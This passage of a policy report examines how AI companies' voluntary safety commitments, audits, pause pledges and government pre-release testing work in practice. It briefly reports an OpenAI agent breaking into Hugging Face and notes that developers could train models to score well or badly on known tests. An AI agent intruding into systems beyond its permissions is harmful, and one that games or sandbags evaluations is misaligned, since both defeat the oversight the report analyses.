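Anthropic therefore scored 2 out of 3, or 67%, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft. The missing point is debatable. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its framework (Anthropic, 2026), and the October 2024 entry describes plans to give staff only temporary access to weights. The company added that many of the security measures on its list were already in place, but did not say which. Anthropic might have received full marks if it had added one clearer sentence, without any change in its security.

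A company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing would score zero, the same as one that left them unprotected, so a zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reasons to stay silent. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something. The average for weights also depends on Palantir's score. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the 11 companies with zero but give it all three points in their full grid of scores, which would raise the average to 23%.

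Some of the high scores are just as uninformative. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of them make neither and got full marks automatically. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. A company could also earn a point while undermining the same goal elsewhere in its business. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

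Much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the promises. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If people who have studied the text disagree about a quarter of the time, a newspaper reader has little chance of judging whether a company has kept its word. The White House also changed which models the promises covered between signings. For the eight companies that joined in September 2023, the promises about particular models applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model, instead of models beyond the industry frontier.

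Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and that companies report publicly on their actions, perhaps after six months. Anthropic already has a web page that lists each of its promises next to what it has done. But such a report would still be the company's own account, and scoring it can't show whether it is true.

### The AI Safety Index

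The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds the judgement of outside experts. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven researchers and governance specialists then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the six areas bear most directly on promises and checks:

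| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | D |
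| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | F |

Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that neither company had one. This is much better evidence of a broken promise than a low score, because it doesn't depend on anyone's grading.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source developers. Mistral releases its weights, so businesses can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anybody can download the model. But it doesn't excuse the missing framework, because Mistral could test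 for dangerous abilities and publish its thresholds before releasing any weights. It arguably has more reason to do so than its rivals, since it can't withdraw a model after release.

Axios also notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. The institute's views affect what the index counts. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could keep every promise it made and still lose credit for not endorsing the statement.

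A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades but might well have ranked the companies similarly. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. However, both exercises rely mostly on what companies disclose, so the rankings may reflect openness as much as safety. The institute acknowledges it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

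### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

An auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether those reports are truthful. Each company that signed the September 2026 accord is to hire one by the end of December. The value of the audits will depend on who pays the auditors, who chooses them, what they can see and who reads their findings.

Research on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them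 from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment can't show which did the most good. A chimney reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon. AI auditors may therefore have more room to please their clients than the auditors in Gujarat did.

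AI companies mostly rely on an arrangement like the one that worked badly there. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers are independent or free to publish. Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. A tester who hopes for more work has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict, though payment doesn't prove that a test was lenient.

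Anthropic's written commitments go further than most companies'. In the announcement of its rewritten framework, Anthropic (2026) promised to appoint outside experts, free of major conflicts of interest, to review some of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The reviewers will see the reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessment, whereas the accord lets companies keep audits private. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request reviews. This makes the choice less dependent on management, though the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance structure. Access is a weaker point, since reviewers may see a complete report but not all the tests behind it.

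The promised reviews may also be rare. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the February version required one only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. None of the company's models needed a review at that point, although it was running pilots. Anthropic also has a third party check each year whether it follows its main procedures. It argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them.

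An audit can also come too late. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing relates to internal use, and it said testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. This is a serious gap, because several of the incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, before any release. Employees might notice problems earlier than an auditor. But of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the institute's reviewers criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

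In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal law requiring the outside audits and embedded evaluators that he had called for in September. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), government agencies or licensed independent organisations would audit the models, and the evaluators would have the same access as employees. That access would let them examine the tests themselves, even before staff started using a new model.

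### Promises to stop

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds. Company documents confirm this for Anthropic and, in a milder form, for OpenAI. The evidence for the other two is the institute's own account that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta also retreated.

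Anthropic weakened its pledge in stages. The original 2023 framework, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Williams and Freund explain that this version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, the company narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 version dropped the pause commitment, although Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and later clarified that it could still choose to pause.

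Anthropic's explanation is partly that its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but a pass doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic also found that the federal government had moved slowly on safety, and concluded that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

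Uncertainty about tests is a better argument for pausing early than for dropping the pause. The argument about competitors is stronger, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic says it recognised from the start that a single company probably couldn't put some of the later safeguards in place alone. It hoped governments would help by then, and made the pledge without knowing whether they would.

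OpenAI kept more of its promise. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. However, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of their own safety advisers. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every large developer adopts a condition like this, one careless company could release all the others from their promises.

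Both companies have nevertheless slowed down since the institute published its index. In August 2026 OpenAI kept some of its advanced training on pause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to its own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The pause was therefore consistent with its framework, though OpenAI also called the framework's original version obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was still pausing internal training or holding back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

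Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30, nine months after dropping its pledge. It postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough by January. So a company may pause without having promised to, but unless it publishes a threshold, outsiders have no standard for judging whether six weeks is enough.

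Anthropic lost some trust when it rewrote its pledge. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let its commitment appear more binding than it was. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who decided that safety commitments from any AI laboratory were worthless, so one company's retreat can damage promises that other companies are keeping. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each revision on its merits, and that a strong presumption against changes makes companies afraid to admit mistakes.

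Anthropic's record partly supports both Karnofsky and his critics. In October 2024 the company published four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this on their own. But in three of the four cases Anthropic's response included changing the policy, and it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. The longer interval may well be sensible, since rushing makes tests worse. But when a company can rewrite a rule it has broken, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change improves the policy or weakens it.

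### How people react to an accusation

Public criticism might still discipline companies if it made people demand regulation. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this with 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Each person answered questions about either disposable plastic in shops or emissions from imported cars. One group first read a neutral text about a parliamentary procedure, and a second read about the companies' voluntary efforts. A third read about the same efforts and then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing, which means exaggerating what they do for the environment. In the plastic version, the article argued that paper packaging was no better for the environment and that companies' green claims were frequently lies.

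The accusation changed opinions of the companies much more than opinions about the law:

| Statement, rated from 1 to 7 | Effect of the accusation, compared with the neutral text |
|---|---|
| The companies' voluntary measures substantially reduce the harm | Down 0.68 |
| Protecting the environment is not in the companies' economic interest | Up 0.48 |
| A new law should make companies report publicly on their progress | No significant change |
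| The law should drastically reduce the use of these products | No significant change |

The first effect is fairly large, about 41% of a standard deviation. Support for compulsory reports was 0.16 points higher among people who read the accusation than among those who read only about the voluntary efforts, but the evidence for this small difference is weak.

Kolcava offers several explanations. Many people already wanted strict rules on disposable plastic, so their support had little room to grow. In the plastic version, the accusation also made people more likely to hold consumers responsible, and some may have decided to shop differently instead of asking for a law. Respondents on the political right, who began with less support for regulation, moved further towards it than those on the left. But political leaning wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about these respondents could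 explain the difference.

AI resembles the plastic case in that most Americans already favour binding safety rules, so an exposé of an empty AI pledge might destroy belief in the pledge but barely change support for a law. But consumers can't protect themselves from a dangerous model by buying a different one, so fewer people would see personal choice as an alternative to regulation. The experiment also used a single article and measured opinions immediately afterwards. The article accused companies of making promises that did little good. An auditor's finding that a company had broken a promise could provoke a stronger reaction. Kolcava concludes that shifts in public opinion alone are unlikely to keep companies in check. He puts more faith in organised campaigns and petitions, and in targets that governments set and back with enforceable rules if voluntary action fails.

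## Government testing of AI models by agreement with companies

Government testers are paid by taxpayers, so they don't have the incentive that company-paid auditors have to go easy on the company. They can also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that few private auditors are cleared to see. Government bodies in the United States and Britain already test some advanced models before release, through public-private partnerships that companies can refuse to join.

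### From the agreement to the release

A partnership usually begins with a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Under the memoranda, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

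NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently give the testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. The version that customers get refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it would partly measure how well the refusals work. Testing without full safeguards shows what the model could do for somebody who got past them. Specialists from other parts of the government may join in, and some of the testing can take place in classified facilities.

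The company then hears about possible safety improvements, but the public hears much less. By May 2026 the American testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST's announcement gave that total but not how many serious problems the testers found or what the companies did about them. The total shows that developers submit models for testing, but not that the tests made any model safer.

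Under these agreements, only the company can delay a release. If testers tell the company two weeks before a launch that its model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, the company can add safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead as planned. If it goes ahead, the testers could complain publicly, but the company might then refuse to let them test its next model.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026 would make government reviews of AI models mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

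The government can already stop a model in other ways, as its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed. A developer that volunteers a model for testing therefore shows it to a government that could restrict it.

### The US Center

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, although NIST didn't explain what had changed.

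The Center's mission has grown beyond safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the Center as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The Center tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but it is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting AI adoption across the American economy first among the Center's focus areas. A body that promotes a product has a reason to avoid test results that would scare off buyers. There is no public evidence that the Center has softened a result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

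No statute created the Center, so until Congress writes it into law, a president can redirect or close it without congressional approval. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would do so and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the Center needed.

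By November 2026 the Center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped releasing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. NIST does, however, list guidance under the Center's new name on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing.

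The evaluations featured on NIST's website include those of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek and Z.ai release their models' weights, so the Center can test the models without permission and criticize them without risking future access. The Center also has a mandate to assess foreign competitors, which may be the simpler explanation for publishing these results.

### The UK institute

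Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, works in much the same way as the US Center. It belongs to a government department, gets early access to models because companies agree to provide it, and leaves release decisions to them. The Associated Press puts the US Center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

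The two bodies have worked together from early on, and in late 2024 they published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Companies evidently tolerate some publication, so the Center's need to keep their cooperation can't fully explain its later silence.

More money doesn't give the British institute more power over a company that refuses testing. Its position is arguably weaker than the American institute's, because most leading developers are American and would have less to fear from annoying the British government than their own.

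### The review framework of August 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a further system of voluntary reviews. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine such models. The order rules out using the framework to impose mandatory licences or permits.

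Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners". These partners get early access so that, for example, a company running critical infrastructure can find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers can use the model. A May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

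The White House announced on August 3 that it had met the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials briefed a larger group of companies on the final version. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this group included Meta and Nvidia, and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

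Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. Without a copy of the rules, a developer will find it hard to prove that it followed them or that the government broke them.

What the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

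- It covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.
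- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents, although an OpenAI agent had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

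When companies submit nearly finished models, testers examine something close to what the public will use. But submitting models this late leaves little time to fix a serious fault, and it can't prevent incidents during training or internal testing.

The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and is not known to have published it since. Yet officials had told companies in August that they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

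### Which parts need to be secret

The government has a good case for classifying the tests themselves. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them without changing how dangerous it was. Attackers might also learn from the questions which abilities worry the government most. These reasons also apply to the threshold to some extent, though companies need to know roughly where it is.

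The framework is different because the executive order didn't classify it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This is a weak reason for withholding the framework, because a list of the offices that take part in a review would reveal nothing dangerous.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the secrecy also leaves American allies uncertain. It was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and the British government didn't respond to questions about this.

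Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so the choice of trusted partners also affects competition between companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no public criteria for choosing them, and proposes that NIST publish some. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It suggests adding independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for funding.

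Such assessors would require time and money, although the centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Because the centers hold contracts with the Defense Department, they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Their help would make it easier to catch a mistake about hacking abilities, but might not make it easier to catch a decision to favour a particular company.

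Secrecy could also affect public support. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll backed the government's existing testing, but they answered in June, before the White House decided to keep the framework private.

### Dependence on the companies

Scholars call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The US Center avoids one common cause because Congress funds it, whereas some drug regulators depend partly on fees from the companies whose products they review. But the Center depends on developers for access to models before release. If a company stopped cooperating, the Center would have to wait for the public release and test the version with safeguards.

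This dependence limits how strict the terms can be. Officials acting under a law can consult companies and then overrule them. In a voluntary scheme, a review that a company finds too slow or intrusive won't happen, so officials have to settle for what the leading developers will accept. This gave the companies that commented on the August framework a say in it, whatever officials thought of their arguments.

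The exclusion of open models may reflect industry influence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before officials presented the framework, and Nvidia staff attended the presentation. But reporters haven't established what Huang asked for, and the administration may have had its own reasons. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a review before release is most useful for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

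Companies can also make government testing less important by hiring their own evaluators, as the September 2026 accord requires. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role that leaves for government testing. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Another reason to keep government testing is that a company can dismiss a private evaluator who displeases it but not a government tester.

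Staff moving between AI companies and government could also lead to capture. The people best able to test advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them, and they may go easy on former colleagues or a future employer. Refusing to hire them would remove much of this risk but would also exclude many of the best candidates. A milder rule could keep new officials out of decisions about their last employer for a year or two.

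### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was briefly the Center's director. There are two accounts of how he lost the job.

A Commerce Department official gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to go in another direction. According to sources cited in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall instead.

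Burns started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post's anonymous sources, whose account is summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

The accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had started. The usual fear about capture is that an official from industry will protect a former employer. If the Post's sources are right, the White House apparently removed Burns because his former employer had fallen out of favour, which is almost the reverse. A defender of the removal could fairly argue that a recent Anthropic employee had a conflict of interest in testing Anthropic's models, but his career was public knowledge when the department chose him,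 and he had also worked for Anthropic's main rival.

Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Losing two directors in three months leaves the agency in a poor position to resist pressure.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes the plan to The Information, a technology news site. A White House official told the site that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the Center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Six months earlier, around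 the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center.

Critics told the Associated Press that the change could let politics or the industry's wishes alter the Center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the Center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a tester whose results reach the president quickly is more useful in an emergency but also easier for the president's staff to pressure. Cairncross also helps run the working group on the September 2026 accord, so the same official would oversee both the companies' promises and the people best placed to discover a broken one.

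Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects to treating model safety as a national security matter, because secrecy and presidential discretion then crowd out concerns such as privacy and consumer protection. The Associated Press contrasts this approach with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. The comparison is imperfect because some model test results could help someone commit a crime, while car crash results don't. But many mistakes a model might make, such as booking the wrong flight, would also be safe to publish.

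### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use the company's Claude models. According to DW, Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

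In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The company sued, arguing in effect that the government was punishing it for speaking out. The government's position on the contract is easier to defend than the designation. A military has good reason not to let a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out, but the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another company.

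Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions while a separate case under a different statute went ahead. Its three judges were far more sympathetic to the government than Lin was, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

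In late August, Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. By June, the department had already completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk.

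Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He may have meant the designation under the other statute. Michael also serves on the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord that Anthropic signed in September.

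The dispute was about military use, not testing, and Anthropic kept cooperating with other parts of the government. It commented on the draft review framework that summer, while its lawsuit was still going on. Outsiders can't tell whether this cooperation means that a testing partnership can survive a bitter dispute elsewhere, or that a company in such a dispute can't risk refusing anything else the government asks for.

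The dispute also makes test results harder to believe. Some people would suspect retaliation if the Center found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, and others would suspect a favour if it cleared a model from a company on better terms with the White House. Americans already trust the federal government less than they trust AI companies to use AI responsibly. Outside experts could check for bias if the Center published its methods and results, but it has mostly kept its tests of unreleased American models private.

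## Why governments accept voluntary terms

Governments often accept voluntary terms, such as the tests AI companies now agree to, even though a legislature could require them by law. Economists who study pollution have been explaining why since the 1990s. They usually argue that a government compares a voluntary deal with its chance of getting a law passed, which may be small.

### A bargain under threat of a law

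Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) sets out the best-known model. A regulator and a firm try to agree on how much the firm will do. If they fail, a law passes with probability p. The law would cost the firm C, and its benefit to the public, minus all costs, would be B. Without a deal, the firm expects to lose pC, so it accepts voluntary terms that cost no more than that. The regulator expects to gain pB, so it accepts terms worth at least that much.

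Suppose C is 100 and B is 150:

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The most the firm will pay | 40 | 10 |
| The least benefit the government will accept | 60 | 15 |
| Deals both accept, as a share of what the law would require | 23% to 63% | 5% to 32% |

The last row also assumes that the first precautions cost the least and do the most good, as is usually the case. Suppose a deal that covers a share q of the law's requirements costs the firm 100q² and brings a net benefit of 150(2q − q²). At p = 0.4, the firm accepts any q up to 0.63, where the cost reaches about 40, and the government accepts any q from 0.23, where the benefit reaches 60. Different curves would give different ranges, but Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show that some deal is always possible if each further precaution costs more and adds less benefit than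 the one before. One such deal sets q equal to p. At p = 0.4, it costs the firm 16, below its limit of 40, and brings a benefit of 96, above the government's minimum of 60.

When the threat of a law is weak, the government will accept a pledge to do a twentieth of what the law would require, because refusing would leave it with only a 10% chance of getting that law. A government's signature is therefore poor evidence that the terms are good. The model also helps explain why officials accept arrangements that most voters reject in polls. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between company standards and government standards as if either were available, while officials have to consider how likely the government standards are.

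Segerson and Miceli conclude in an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), that a stronger threat of legislation generally produces a stronger deal. If a law is likely enough, the deal can reach the best level for society, though nothing guarantees it.

### What the model assumes

Both sides know p, C and B. The regulator wants what is best for the public, the firm keeps its word, and the government gives up its plans for a law in return. The basic version has a single firm, or an industry that acts as one. Fleckinger and Glachant point out that the chance of a law is also fixed in advance.

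Voluntary deals mostly look worse without these assumptions. When several firms are involved, each can leave the precautions to the others, since a pledge that prevents a law prevents it for everyone. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make a deal less likely. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the September 2026 accord, but they would benefit as much as the signatories if it kept Congress from acting.

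In Glachant's (2004) model, the firm can lobby the legislature and the deal is not assumed to be enforceable. The deal never achieves the best result for society, but it sometimes does better than the law that lobbying would have produced. The economist Hansen found that a deal can even leave society worse off. Hansen also found that a legislative veto reduces this risk without removing it, but Congress had no vote on the accord.

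Passing a law also takes effort that officials could spend on something else. If securing a 40% chance of the law in the example took effort worth 10, the government would accept a deal worth as little as 50, rather than 60.

### Where the threat comes from

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how firms can weaken the threat of a law before anyone negotiates. Consumers have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so they campaign only if the law would add more benefit than the campaign would cost. Suppose the law is worth 150 to them and campaigning would cost 100. If firms voluntarily provide a little over 50 of that benefit, the law would add less than 100, so consumers would not campaign. If campaigning cost 140, firms would need to provide only a little over 10.

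On this account, industries behave best when their critics are well organised. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and found that firms cut their releases in response to growing membership. This measure is imperfect because places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who care about pollution.

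Voluntary action can also make officials less keen on a law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise p by working harder to persuade the legislature. If a firm has already acted, a law would achieve less, so the regulator makes less effort, p falls, and the firm gets easier terms when negotiations begin. Society ends up worse off than if the firm had waited for the negotiations. But this depends on the order of events. Fleckinger and Glachant note that an earlier model, in which the regulator tried for a law first and offered subsidies if that failed, gave the opposite result.

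Much the same could have happened with AI. By September 2026 the companies already had safety frameworks and testing agreements, so an official could think a law would add less than it would have in 2023.

### The president's reasons for the accord

The bargaining model assumes that the government wants a law and accepts a pledge because the law may fail, but Trump didn't want the law. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reports that two weeks before the signing he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". If the president thinks a law would do more harm than good, B is negative for him, and he'll accept even a very weak pledge as long as it doesn't slow the companies down.

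The companies don't fit the model very well either, since the leaders of three of the six signatories had asked for stricter oversight than the accord provides.

Asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, responded on the Senate floor the same day with an objection about incentives, which applies even if the executives are outstanding people. He asked whether companies approaching the biggest share sales in history would restrain themselves when restraint could lower the share price.

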